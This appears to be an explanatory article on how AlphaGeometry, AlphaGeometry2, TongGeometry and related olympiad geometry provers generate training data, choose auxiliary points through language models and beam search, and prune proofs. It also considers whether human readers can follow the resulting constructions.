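# Auxiliary constructions found by AlphaGeometry and similar geometry provers: how they arise and whether people can follow them

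## What is an auxiliary construction, and why is it hard to find?

An auxiliary construction is a point, line or circle that a geometry problem does not mention and that a solver adds to the figure to make a proof possible. Greek geometers called this part of a proof *kataskeue* and kept it separate from the demonstration that follows. *Intelligent Tutoring for Auxiliary Constructions in Geometry Proofs* (2017) describes finding auxiliary constructions as a particularly difficult task in school geometry, and one that few tutoring programs teach.

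Several computer programs now add such constructions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for high-school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model that proposes extra points with a deduction engine that derives what follows from them. AlphaGeometry2, presented in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), has a richer problem language, a faster engine and larger language models. HAGeo, presented in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), chooses points by simple rules and numerical calculation, without a language model. TongGeometry (Chi Zhang and colleagues, 2024)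 combines neural models with a guided tree search.

A reader can check a proof from one of these programs line by line and still have no idea where the extra point came from. How much that matters depends on what such points do, which a very small theorem can illustrate.

### The isosceles triangle

Trinh and colleagues illustrate their system with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry first runs its engine on the triangle alone and finds no proof. The language model then proposes one construction, the midpoint D of BC.

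Now there are two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and the triangles share the side AD. All three pairs of sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle between AB and BD equals the angle between AC and CD. These are the angles the problem asked about, because D lies on BC.

Most people can explain why D is there. The triangle is symmetric, and D is the point where the line of symmetry crosses the base. D could also be defined as the foot of the perpendicular from A to BC, or as the point where the bisector of angle A meets BC, because these are all the same point.

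But the theorem can be proved without adding D. Euclid extended the two equal sides beyond the base and marked a point on each, because at that stage of the *Elements* he had neither the three-sides test for congruence nor a way to bisect a segment. A later proof, usually credited to Pappus, adds no points and compares triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle read in the other order. So whether a proof needs a construction, and which one, depends on the steps the prover may take. Trinh and colleagues likewise say that in their own system, a good strategy for adding points must depend on the engine that will use them.

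### Two ways for a machine to prove a theorem

Turning the figure into algebra avoids this difficulty. With B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y), the assumption AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to c(2x − c) = 0. The claim that the base angles are equal becomes y/x = y/(c − x), or y(c − 2x) = 0. Since B and C are different points, c is not zero, so 2x = c and the claim follows.

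Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün devised in the late 1970s, and the Gröbner basis method do this systematically. Both express a theorem as polynomial equations and check whether the equations of the hypotheses imply the equation of the conclusion. Trinh and colleagues note that the two methods can in theory decide every problem on their olympiad test, but the polynomials grow so large that many runs do not finish even with 48 hours for each problem.

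The algebra produces a verdict backed by a long calculation. Some of the geometry is still readable in the triangle example, where 2x = c means that A lies above the midpoint of BC. There is little hope of reading the polynomials of an olympiad figure this way.

A classical proof, by contrast, deduces new facts about angles, lengths, triangles and circles from earlier ones. Much of the literature calls such proofs "synthetic". All four programs named above work this way, which is why they need auxiliary constructions. The border between the two families isn't always clear. In 1993, Chou, Gao and Zhang used the area method to generate readable proofs for more than 400 problems. Duan and colleagues classify this method as classical, while Chervonyi and colleagues classify it as algebraic.

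### The deduction engine

AlphaGeometry's proving engine has an older design than its language model. The design comes from *A Deductive Database Approach to Automated Geometry Theorem Proving and Discovering* (Chou, Gao and Zhang, 2000), which introduced a program that stores facts about a figure and adds new ones by applying fixed rules. The engine's language has nine kinds of statement: two segments are equal, two lines are perpendicular or parallel, three points lie on a line, four points lie on a circle, two angles or two ratios of lengths are equal, and an angle or a ratio has a given value.

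Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, then that fact holds". For example, if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of AC, then MN is parallel to BC. The engine tries its rules on all combinations of points, stores any new facts, and repeats until a full round adds nothing. The resulting set of facts is the deduction closure of the figure, and if it contains the theorem, the engine has a proof.

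If the theorem is missing from the closure, it may be false, or it may be true but need a rule that the engine lacks or a point that the figure lacks. *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* (Baeta and Quaresma, 2023) points out that the deductive database method gives readable proofs but is not a decision procedure, and that the number of theorems it can prove depends on the rules it is given.

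Rules like these handle addition and subtraction poorly, and much of olympiad geometry consists of adding and subtracting angles. AlphaGeometry therefore has a second component that does linear algebra and relies on a particular way of measuring angles.

In school geometry, angles have a size but no direction, so many theorems split into cases. For example, if points A, B, C and D lie on a circle, the angles ACB and ADB are equal when C and D are on the same side of the line AB, but add up to 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. A directed angle is the angle through which one line must turn, in a fixed direction, to become parallel to another. It is measured modulo 180 degrees, so 200 degrees and 20 degrees are the same. With directed angles, ACB = ADB in both cases.

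They also make angles easy to compute with. Give each line one number, s(AB), its angle to the horizontal modulo 180 degrees. The directed angle ABC is then s(AB) − s(BC), and the statement that the base angles of the isosceles triangle are equal becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(BC) − s(CA).

Taking logarithms puts equal ratios in the same form, so AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine expresses distances as differences between the positions of points along a line. Every equality then has the form a − b = c − d, and the engine can put all the coefficients in one large table and simplify it by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding and subtracting equations until the unknowns separate.

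Trinh and colleagues give a small example with five unknowns and three equations:

- a − b = b − c, which is the same as a + c = 2b
- d − c = a − d, which is the same as a + c = 2d
- b − c = c − e, which is the same as b + e = 2c

The first two lines have the same left-hand side, so 2b = 2d and therefore b = d, a new fact that no single input equation contained. If the letters are positions on a ruler, b and d are both halfway between a and c. The third equation isn't needed for this result and only lets the elimination express the other unknowns, as a = 1.5d − 0.5e and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. Once the table is in this reduced form, the engine picks out every pair of equal quantities and every pair of equal differences.

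(With directed angles the step from 2b = 2d to b = d needs some care, because modulo 180 degrees it leaves open that b and d differ by 90. The two bisectors of a pair of crossing lines differ in just this way. A numerical copy of the figure can tell them apart, and AlphaGeometry's environment verifies each step numerically as well as logically.)

The two components take turns. If a rule shows that AB is parallel to CD, the equation s(AB) − s(CD) = 0 is added to the algebra. If the algebra then shows that two angles are equal, the rules can use them to look for similar triangles. This continues until neither component adds anything new, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors. Trinh and colleagues call the combination DD + AR, and later papers write DDAR. Nothing in it is random or learned, so the same figure always gives the same closure.

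### Why the engine cannot add points by itself

In the rule about midpoints, the points after the word "then" are all among A, B, C, M and N, which appear before it. Like all the rules, it connects points already in the figure without adding new ones. This is also why the engine stops, since a finite number of points allows only a finite number of facts.

A prover could have a rule that creates points, such as "any two points have a midpoint", but the process would never end. A triangle would gain three midpoints in the first round, and the resulting six points would make fifteen pairs, most of which have new midpoints. Each extra point also slows down everything else. Chervonyi and colleagues estimate that the original AlphaGeometry's search for similar triangles could, in the worst case, take time proportional to the eighth power of the number of points, so doubling the points would multiply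 the time by 256.

So something outside the engine has to choose a construction, and there are very many to choose from. Suppose a figure has ten points in no special position. They determine 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point in another, 120 centres of circles through three points, 360 feet of perpendiculars and 630 new crossings of lines. These five operations alone give 1,245 candidates for a single construction. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO uses three auxiliary points, and 1,245 cubed is almost two billion. Some operations also take a free number, such as the size of the angle ABX when a solver adds a point X, so they have no finite list of candidates.

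A failed attempt also doesn't help much with the next one. Adding a point enlarges the deductive closure whether or not the point is useful, and the goal is either in the closure or not. If a proof needs two points together, each may look useless alone.

Sometimes a useful auxiliary point coincides with a point already in the figure, so the finished drawing shows both as a single dot. Chervonyi and colleagues describe a problem in which two lines a and b cross at X and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle ω. Proving this directly can be hard. It can be easier to construct a second point X′ where a meets ω, and then prove that X′ also lies on b. Since a and b cross only at X, X′ and X are the same point, so X lies on ω.

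The same difficulty arises in other parts of mathematics, where a proof may need an object that doesn't appear in the theorem. Trinh and colleagues call producing such objects exogenous term generation and regard it as the main obstacle to proving many hard theorems by machine. Having a huge number of candidates doesn't necessarily make the choice hard, though, because many different points may serve the same purpose. Duan and colleagues report that even adding points at random, over a few thousand attempts, can solve surprisingly many problems.

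### Earlier answers

Researchers have worked on auxiliary constructions since the beginning of automated geometry. Herbert Gelernter's 1959 program, which ran on an IBM 704, proved many theorems from high-school textbooks and final examinations. Until AlphaGeometry, researchers nearly always approached the problem by listing, by hand, the situations in which adding a certain point tends to help.

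Chou and colleagues supplied 18 such construction rules alongside 75 deduction rules. One applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. It extends AO beyond O by its own length to a point C, making ABC a right-angled isosceles triangle with O at the midpoint of its longest side. Duan and colleagues mention another rule, which adds P, the midpoint of AD, when M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD. It is easy to see why P helps. By the midpoint rule, PM is parallel to BD and PN is parallel to AC, so P connects M and N to two lines that had no visible relation to them.

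Rules like these come with their reasons, because a person had a reason for writing each one. But Trinh and colleagues object that hand-written rules capture only the part of human experience that fits into a fixed template. Their own model instead learned to propose points by training on theorems that a program had generated. This removes the limit, but it also means that no person had a purpose in mind for a point before the model proposed it.

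### The standard test

Most comparisons between these programs use IMO-AG-30 (called IMO-30 in some papers), a set of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that Trinh and colleagues assembled. They rewrote each problem in a narrow language that builds the figure point by point. After setting aside combinatorial geometry, they could do this for 75% of the geometry problems they considered. The set also excludes geometric inequalities. Chervonyi and colleagues report that the original language covers 66% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2's language covers 88%, but still excludes inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations and figures with an arbitrary number of points.

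Translating a problem can also change the claim to be proved. In Problem 1 of 2004, contestants had to show that a point P lies between B and C. The translated version requires only a proof that P lies on the line BC, which is a weaker claim. Contestants worked from the full statement in ordinary language, which is one reason why comparisons with human medallists are rough.

The set has only 30 problems, so solving one more or one fewer changes a program's score by over three percentage points. The problems are also not very hard on the whole. Duan and colleagues looked at difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese olympiad platform, on a scale from 1 to 7, and found 21 of the problems rated below 3 and none at 6 or above.

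## How does a model learn to add points from random diagrams?

Training a language model takes a very large number of examples, but few olympiad geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read. Trinh and colleagues avoided this shortage by generating each problem together with its solution. Their program draws a random figure, lets the deduction engine derive everything it can, and then decides which points belong to the problem and which to the solution. The program never has to search for a useful point, because the point was in the figure from the start.

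### From a random figure to a theorem

The program builds a figure one step at a time, picking each step at random from a fixed list of actions. One action adds a midpoint, another adds an excentre (the centre of a circle that touches one side of a triangle and the extensions of the other two), and another adds a point X so that the angle ABX has a given size. Each step places a new point relative to existing points, which avoids the contradictions that could arise if the program wrote down facts at random, such as a triangle with two right angles.

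The deduction engine then computes the figure's closure, which is every fact it can derive from the premises. For each fact, it stores the facts used to derive it, so the closure forms a network running from the premises to the most remote conclusions. Any fact in this network can serve as a theorem. To find its proof, the program follows the stored links back to the premises, a step called traceback, and ignores every other fact.

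A fact can often be derived in more than one way, and the program looks for a short derivation. If the engine has a = b, b = c, c = d and also a = d, the traceback for a = d uses the direct link and leaves out b and c. For a fact that came from the algebra, the program solves a small optimisation problem to find the minimal combination of input equations that gives the result. In the earlier example with five unknowns, this step would drop the third equation from the proof that b = d. For facts about several points on one line or circle, finding the smallest set of supporting facts is computationally intractable in general, so the program uses a quick approximation.

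The result is a theorem with a set of premises, a conclusion and a proof. The engine can prove it unaided at this stage, because the premises include all the points the proof needs. To turn the theorem into a training example of an auxiliary construction, the program identifies the points that the conclusion mentions and any points needed to construct them. Any other points in the premises are needed for the proof but not to state the theorem. Trinh and colleagues call these points the dependency difference and move them from the premises into the proof.

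### The altitudes of a triangle

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the classic theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. An altitude is the line through a corner perpendicular to the opposite side.

Suppose the program draws a triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It then adds D, where BH meets AC, and E, where CH meets AB, and perhaps a few more points that turn out not to matter. The closure includes the fact that AH is perpendicular to BC, which means H also lies on the third altitude.

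The traceback leads to a proof that uses two circles. The angles BDC and BEC are both right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on a circle. The angles ADH and AEH are also right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on another circle. Two points on a circle give equal directed angles over the same chord. Writing s(AB) again for the direction of the line AB, the chord HE of the circle through A, D, H and E gives

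s(AH) − s(AE) = s(DH) − s(DE),

and the chord BE of the circle through B, C, D and E gives

s(DB) − s(DE) = s(CB) − s(CE).

Since D, H and B lie on one line, s(DH) = s(DB), and the right-hand side of the first equation equals the left-hand side of the second. Therefore

s(AH) − s(AE) = s(CB) − s(CE), or s(AH) − s(CB) = s(AE) − s(CE).

But AE is the line AB and CE is the line CH, and these are perpendicular by assumption. So AH and BC are perpendicular as well.

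The conclusion involves only A, H, B and C, and H can be defined without D or E, so the dependency difference is D and E. In the training example, the premises describe the triangle and the point H, the conclusion is that AH is perpendicular to BC, and the proof begins by constructing D and E. The engine can deduce nothing useful from four points and two perpendicular pairs, but adding D and E produces two circles it can use.

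Whether a point belongs to the problem or the solution depends on how the program happened to build the figure. If it had placed D and E first and then defined H as the intersection of BD and CE, the statement would need both points, and the same geometry would count as a theorem without any auxiliary construction.

### Removing idle points

The theorem can also be proved with D alone. Triangles ABD and HCD both have a right angle at D, and sides AB and BD of the first are perpendicular to sides HC and CD of the second, respectively. The triangles are therefore similar, which gives DA : DB = DH : DC. So turning triangle ADH through 90 degrees about D and resizing it gives triangle BDC. This takes AH to BC, so the two lines are perpendicular.

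AlphaGeometry's engine can find an argument of this kind, so E is unnecessary even though the proof with two circles uses it. Traceback alone doesn't detect this. It finds a small set of reasons for each step, but the whole proof may still use more points than the theorem requires. Trinh and colleagues report that many of their raw proofs contained vacuous constructions, which had little to do with the argument and could be discarded.

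They therefore prune every proof. The program removes a subset of the auxiliary points, runs the engine again on what is left, and checks whether it still reaches the conclusion. It does this for every subset and keeps the smallest proof it finds. (AlphaGeometry prunes in the same way after a successful search.)

A language model learns to continue a text the way its training texts continue. Without pruning, if many of those texts opened with a point that the proof doesn't need, the model would learn to propose such points. Nothing in the examples would distinguish them from useful points, since both appear in correct proofs. Unneeded points would also use up attempts during a search.

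The computation needed to try every subset grows quickly. Ten auxiliary points have more than a thousand subsets, and each requires a run of the engine. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues replaced this with a greedy method that goes through the points once, starting with those on which no other point depends, and discards each point that the proof doesn't need. Ten points then take ten checks, but the remaining set may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a theorem can be proved either with a point P or with two points Q and R. If the program tries removing P first, it discards P because Q and R suffice. It can then remove neither Q nor R, so the training example contains two constructions where one would be enough.

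Pruning also makes the training data depend on the engine, because it keeps a point only if that engine can't complete the proof without it. If the engine had a built-in rule that the altitudes of a triangle meet at one point, pruning would remove both D and E, and the model would learn nothing about constructions from the theorem.

### What the model learns from

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. They sampled nearly 1 billion figures and obtained about 500 million proofs. Many were the same theorem written in a different order, and removing duplicates left 100 million. Only about 9 million of these contained an auxiliary construction.

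Most of the example proofs are short. Only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test. The longest has 247 steps but only two auxiliary constructions.

The language model trained on these examples is small, with 151 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Each example is a line of text that gives the premises, then the conclusion, then the proof. The model learns to predict each symbol from those before it. In the theorem about altitudes, the text describes the triangle and H, then states the claim about AH and BC, and the model learns that the next step is to construct the point where BH and AC meet.

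The training examples don't explain why a point was added. The deductions after it show how the proof uses the point, but the model has to produce the point before it reaches those deductions. The examples also include no plausible points that failed to lead to a proof. Each example gives only one solution, although a problem may have several, as Chervonyi and colleagues point out, so a different and equally good point counts as a wrong prediction during training.

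Training had two phases. In pretraining, the model learned from all 100 million proofs, including the 91% that are pure deduction. In fine-tuning, it continued on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary constructions, which is closer to its job during a proof search. Trinh and colleagues then left out one phase at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Training | Problems solved on IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|
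| Both phases | 25 |
| Pretraining only | 23 |
| Fine-tuning only | 21 |
| No language model (engine alone) | 14 |

Pretraining helps a lot, even though the engine carries out all the deductions during a search. Trinh and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the engine's output makes the model better at adding points. This is plausible, because which points are useful depends on what the engine can deduce, and the deduction proofs show what it can deduce.

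But the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The full model trained for 11 million steps, 10 million of them in pretraining, while the model without pretraining trained for only 1 million, so it may have done worse because it trained less. The amount of data matters too, since AlphaGeometry also solved only 21 problems when Trinh and colleagues trained it on 20% of the data. All these differences are only two to four problems out of 30. The way the training data are generated is better evidence that the constructions depend on the engine, because the engine determines which points count as necessary in the pruning step.

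AlphaGeometry2's models train in a single phase, without separate fine-tuning, on about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. The random figures are up to twice as large as AlphaGeometry's, and the proofs are up to ten times as long. The training set also includes theorems about moving points. The generator tracks which points control the movement of others, so if it finds that A, B, C and D lie on a circle, and D moves with some point that doesn't affect A, B or C, it can produce the theorem that D moves along a fixed circle.

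The models learn something useful very early in training. Chervonyi and colleagues found that after only 250 training steps, one model solved 27 of 50 IMO problems with the engine and a simple search. The engine alone solves 16, and the same kind of search with a fully trained model solves 38. About half of the gain over the engine therefore came within a tiny part of the training, though these figures don't show how much of that gain the search would have achieved with untrained guesses.

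### How much human geometry is in the data?

The phrase "without human demonstrations" in the title of AlphaGeometry's paper is accurate as a description of the training examples. Trinh and colleagues used no human problems or proofs to generate them. When they checked the finished data, they found none of the 30 problems in their olympiad test. They did find nearly 20 problems from a collection of 231, mostly well-known theorems and moderately difficult exercises, so the random process had produced some known problems by itself.

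Most of the generated theorems also look unlike human ones because they are not symmetrical. People who write geometry problems like symmetry, such as a figure that stays the same if B and C trade places, and they often add auxiliary points in matching pairs for the same reason. The generator does not select for symmetry, so a model trained on its theorems may well propose a single point where a person would have looked for a matching pair.

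People chose the list of construction actions, though. It includes centroids, incentres and excentres because geometers have found over centuries that these points have interesting properties. A program could define endlessly many other points of a triangle, but nearly all of them would be useless. A point on the list is also far more likely to appear in a random diagram. For example, the centroid is where the lines from a triangle's corners to the midpoints of the opposite sides meet. A program that knew only midpoints and lines would have to choose two midpoints of the same triangle and then cross the right two lines, but a program with the centroid on its list needs only one choice. Trinh and colleagues say that random sampling rediscovered known theorems because of such composite actions.

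The deduction rules come from people as well. Two text files contain much of what people supplied, one with the definitions of the constructions and one with the rules. *Newclid* (2024), a paper on a more user-friendly replacement for AlphaGeometry, points out that some rules exist only in the program code.

People decided which kinds of points the program can make and which steps it can take with them. The model learns from random figures which point to add to a given problem. When AlphaGeometry adds a midpoint, a reader will know what a midpoint is but may find it hard to understand why it should be the midpoint of that particular segment.

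Some of AlphaGeometry2's models also learned from human mathematics. Chervonyi and colleagues took a version of Google's Gemini model that had already been trained on public mathematical data and trained it further on the generated theorems. It solved about as many IMO problems as a model of the same size trained from scratch. The two models proposed somewhat different points, and the full system performed better when it used both. Human mathematical text therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning to add points, but it somewhat affects which points a model proposes.

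InternGeometry, a more recent system, moves further from specialised training. It is a language-model agent that repeatedly proposes both statements to prove and points to add. In *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) contrast it with expert models such as AlphaGeometry2, which rely heavily on large-scale data generation and search.

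### Steering the generator with olympiad problems

TongGeometry also learns from generated theorems, but it uses statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems to guide the generation. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree of figures in which each branch adds something to the drawing. The program saves promising figures and returns to them later. One of these contains a mixtilinear incircle, which touches two sides of a triangle and the circle through its corners, and is a favourite source of olympiad problems. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2026.

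The search ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, about as much computing as AlphaGeometry's three days on 100,000 processors. It produced 6.7 billion theorems, all of which need auxiliary constructions, and 4.1 billion of them are symmetric.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 | TongGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of figures | Random sampling | Random sampling, larger figures | Search guided by 196 olympiad problems |
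| Theorems | 100 million | About 300 million | 6.7 billion |
| Share with auxiliary points | 9% | 50% | 100% |

The total of 6.7 billion theorems somewhat overstates their variety. Zhang and colleagues count each combination of a figure, a set of auxiliary points and a goal as a separate theorem, and many theorems differ only in the goal. There are about 71 million different pairs of figure and auxiliary points, or roughly 95 theorems per pair on average.

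One symmetric theorem in the data uses the same figure as the altitude example. In a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H, the centre of the circle through the feet of the altitudes is the midpoint between A and the centre of the circle through B, C and H. Swapping B and C leaves the statement unchanged, and analogous statements hold for the other two corners. Zhang and colleagues note that the olympiad community already knew this lemma.

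Chervonyi and colleagues mention TongGeometry's approach but chose not to follow it. They start strictly from random figures, because this rules out leaks from human problems into the training data and lets the program explore theorems that people might never have considered. However, a random generator uses much of its computation on theorems unlike anything in a competition. It makes sense to train on competition-like problems if the aim is to solve olympiad problems. If the aim is to produce constructions that people recognise, symmetric figures built on familiar configurations seem better to learn from, although the size and make-up of the data don't establish that TongGeometry's points are easier to follow.

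The guidance complicates one of TongGeometry's results. Besides IMO-AG-30, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 225 olympiad problems. It solved 183, while AlphaGeometry solved 102. They describe the 225 as selected from the pool of 196 problems that guided the search. The numbers can't both be right, but the test problems evidently overlap with the guiding ones. The problems themselves don't appear in the training data, but that data came from a search tuned to problems of this kind, so the comparison favours TongGeometry over AlphaGeometry, whose generator had no such guidance.

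Zhang and colleagues report that even with more data, their models still fail on many problems that need several new points. The number of examples falls roughly exponentially as the chain of constructions gets longer, and they suspect this is the cause.

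## How does the prover choose a point during a proof search?

AlphaGeometry begins each problem by running the deduction engine on the original figure. If the engine doesn't derive the goal, the language model writes one construction from the text of the problem. The engine adds the constructed point to the figure and runs again. If the goal is still missing, the model writes another construction, with the first one added to its input. The loop ends when the engine reaches the goal or the search hits a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

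A construction is a short line of text that names a new point and gives one or two conditions for it. In the isosceles triangle, the midpoint of BC could appear as "D such that B, D and C lie on one line, and DB = DC".

The engine sends very little information back to the original model. Chervonyi and colleagues describe this link as minimal: the engine receives the constructions, and the model stops proposing them once the engine finds a proof. If a new point lets the engine derive twenty new pairs of equal angles but not the goal, those facts do not affect the model's next proposal, because its input contains only the problem and the earlier constructions.

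### What the ranking score measures

The model can write many different constructions for the same figure, so the program needs a way to rank them. It uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model gives every possible next symbol a probability, and the probability of a whole construction is the product over its symbols. Three symbols with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.2. If the next construction on the same path has a probability of 0.1, the two together score 0.02. (Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same order.)

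Trinh and colleagues use each path's score as the search's value function, which determines which attempts to continue. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which presents a more recent geometry system, also ranks constructions by log probability. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaGeometry's proposals as "high-probability auxiliary points".

A high score means that the text resembles what came next in the training proofs of similar problems. Because pruning removed most unnecessary points from those proofs, the score is related to the chance that the engine will now find a proof, but it does not estimate that chance, and a higher-scoring point is not always more likely to lead to a proof.

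One point can have several descriptions. In the isosceles triangle, D is the point on BC with DB = DC, and also the point on BC with AD perpendicular to BC. The model has to divide its probability between these two descriptions, so a useful point with many descriptions may rank below a worse point with only one. A useful point also gets a low score if its construction is rare in the training data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GenesisGeo* that this rarity sometimes causes their prover to fail.

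TongGeometry has a model that proposes points and a separate value model. In a comparison by Chervonyi and colleagues, it solves 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 without the value model and all 30 with it.

The model's most probable construction is usually not enough to find a proof. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2 on 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary constructions. It solved two when it had one attempt per problem and always chose the most probable symbol. It solved nine when it had 32 attempts, sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Less random sampling produced too many repeats, and more random sampling produced more text with broken syntax. Because the sampling is random, AlphaGeometry2 could try different points on another run and find a different proof.

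### Beam search

AlphaGeometry explores constructions using beam search. A beam is one partial attempt, made up of the original figure and the constructions added so far. In each round, the model generates 32 candidates for the next construction of every beam, and the engine tries each one. If none leads to a proof, the program keeps the 512 highest-scoring beams and starts another round, up to a maximum of 16 rounds.

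These settings put a ceiling on the number of candidates:

- In round 1, the original figure is the only beam, so there are 32 candidates, and the program keeps them all.
- In round 2, 32 beams give 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidates, and the program keeps 512.
- In each of rounds 3 to 16, 512 beams give 512 × 32 = 16,384 candidates, which makes 229,376 over the fourteen rounds.

The total is at most 230,432 candidates for one problem, and it is lower if the search succeeds early or if some candidates are duplicates or impossible to construct. If the search discarded no candidates, the sixteenth round alone would have 32 to the power of 16, more than a million billion billion.

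The search covers only a small part of the possible constructions. There are almost two billion ways to add three points to the earlier ten-point figure, but AlphaGeometry has tried at most 17,440 candidates by the end of its third round. It relies on the model to propose a useful one.

The search needs a lot of computing power. If each run of the engine took one minute, 230,432 runs would take 160 days on a single processor. Trinh and colleagues used 10,000 processors for the engine, shared across the 30 test problems, and four graphics processors per problem for the language model. They chose 32 candidates per beam because a larger batch would not fit in the memory of one graphics processor.

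They also tried much smaller searches:

| Beams | Rounds | Most candidates per problem | Problems solved on IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 230,432 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 3,872 | 21 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,056 | 21 |
| Engine alone | – | 0 | 14 |

A search with two rounds can add at most two constructions. Since the engine solves 14 problems by itself, seven of the eleven additional problems that AlphaGeometry solves with its language model need no more than two. The other four account for nearly all of the difference in search effort. The pattern is similar for AlphaGeometry2, whose best setting for a single search was 128 beams and four rounds, which allows at most 9,248 candidates. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a larger search solved no more problems.

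### What pruning hides

A successful beam may contain constructions that the proof doesn't need. For example, the model might add a point E to the isosceles triangle in the first round and the midpoint D in the second. The engine then finds a proof, although D alone would have been enough. After the search, AlphaGeometry prunes the proof in the same way it prunes its training examples. This removes E, so the reader sees a proof with only D added.

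The reader also doesn't see the other beams. AlphaGeometry adds one construction per round, so it can't have found its three-point solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO before the third round, by which time up to 1,056 other candidates had failed. People also leave failed attempts out of written solutions, but the number left out here limits what a reader can infer. The three points in the finished proof might have been near the bottom of the model's ranking, so their aptness isn't evidence that the model was good at choosing them.

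Pruning also can't replace a clumsy set of points with a better one. According to Zhu and colleagues, AlphaGeometry2's solution to Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO uses 13 auxiliary points. While developing GenesisGeo, they found a proof that uses only two, and an IMO gold medallist confirmed that it was correct. Pruning the 13-point proof could produce the two-point proof only if both points were already among the 13. The number of points in a machine's proof therefore depends partly on where its search happened to succeed, and not only on how many points the theorem requires.

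### Search trees that share facts

AlphaGeometry2 changes what the model receives. Besides the problem, its input contains three lists of facts about the figure:

- facts that the engine can derive from the premises
- further facts that the engine can derive if it also assumes the goal
- further facts that hold numerically in the drawing, although the engine can't derive them even with the goal

Using the second list resembles working backwards from the goal. In the altitude theorem, the goal is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. If we assume this, the directed angle between AH and BH equals the one between BC and AC, because AH is perpendicular to BC and BH is perpendicular to AC. A construction that proves this equality would also prove the theorem. The third list is closer to what a person notices in an accurate drawing, such as four points that seem to lie on a circle. The choice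 of a new point can therefore depend both on what the engine has proved and on what it has not yet proved.

AlphaGeometry2 also runs several beam searches in parallel, which Chervonyi and colleagues call search trees because each attempt branches into further attempts. Some trees add one new point at a time, much as AlphaGeometry does. In others, the model may add several points at once. The trees also differ in width and depth. For example, one setting uses 64 beams and ten rounds, while another uses 512 beams and four rounds.

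In one kind of search tree, the program writes the start of the construction and the model completes it. The program chooses equally often among conditions such as "these two distances are equal" and "these three points lie on a line", so the search includes constructions that the model would rarely begin by itself.

The trees share facts through a common database. Suppose one tree adds a point P, and the engine then proves that A, B, C and D lie on a circle but doesn't reach the goal. If these four points belong to the original problem, the fact remains true without P, because anyone could add P again and repeat the proof. The program stores the fact, and a second tree can use it with a different point Q.

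A proof that uses this lemma needs P as well as Q. The two points may come from different trees and have no direct connection, with P there only to show that A, B, C and D lie on a circle. A reader who expects every point to bear directly on the final goal could easily find P puzzling.

With a single search tree, AlphaGeometry2 solves 38 of 50 IMO problems, and the full system solves 42. Sharing facts may not account for the whole difference, because the full system also uses several language models and more varied searches.

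### Giving a point a second name

The original AlphaGeometry engine can't accept two points with different names and the same coordinates. AlphaGeometry2 can, so it can use the technique from the earlier example, where a second point X′ on the line a and the circle ω turned out to be X, the intersection of a and b. The language model has to propose X′, and the engine makes the remaining deductions.

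By a well-known theorem, if the altitudes of an acute triangle ABC meet at H, then the mirror image of H in the line BC lies on the circle through A, B and C.

To match the example, let ω be this circle, let a be the line AH, and let b be the mirror image of the line BH in BC. The mirror image of H lies on a, because a is perpendicular to BC. It also lies on b, because H lies on BH. So the mirror image of H is the point X where a and b cross. The proof then goes as follows:

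1. Construct X′ as the point other than A where the line AH meets ω.
2. Since A, B, X′ and C lie on a circle, the angles CBX′ and CAX′ are equal.
3. AX′ is perpendicular to BC, so the angle CAX′ is 90 degrees minus the angle of the triangle at C. BH is perpendicular to AC, so the angle CBH has the same size.
4. Therefore BX′ and BH make equal angles with BC, on opposite sides of it. This means that X′ lies on b.
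5. X and X′ both lie on a and on b. Two different lines cross only once, so X = X′, and X lies on ω.

Step 2 would not be available for X, because that X lies on the circle is exactly what we want to prove. X′ is on the circle by definition, so the proof can use the circle from the start. (This theorem also has a short direct proof. In harder problems, the direct route may be much more difficult.)

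Once the engine has proved that two points coincide, it can use any fact about one of them for the other. AlphaGeometry2 used this technique on a problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist, the list of candidate problems for the contest. It reflected a point Z across a line and proved that the reflected point was the existing point X.

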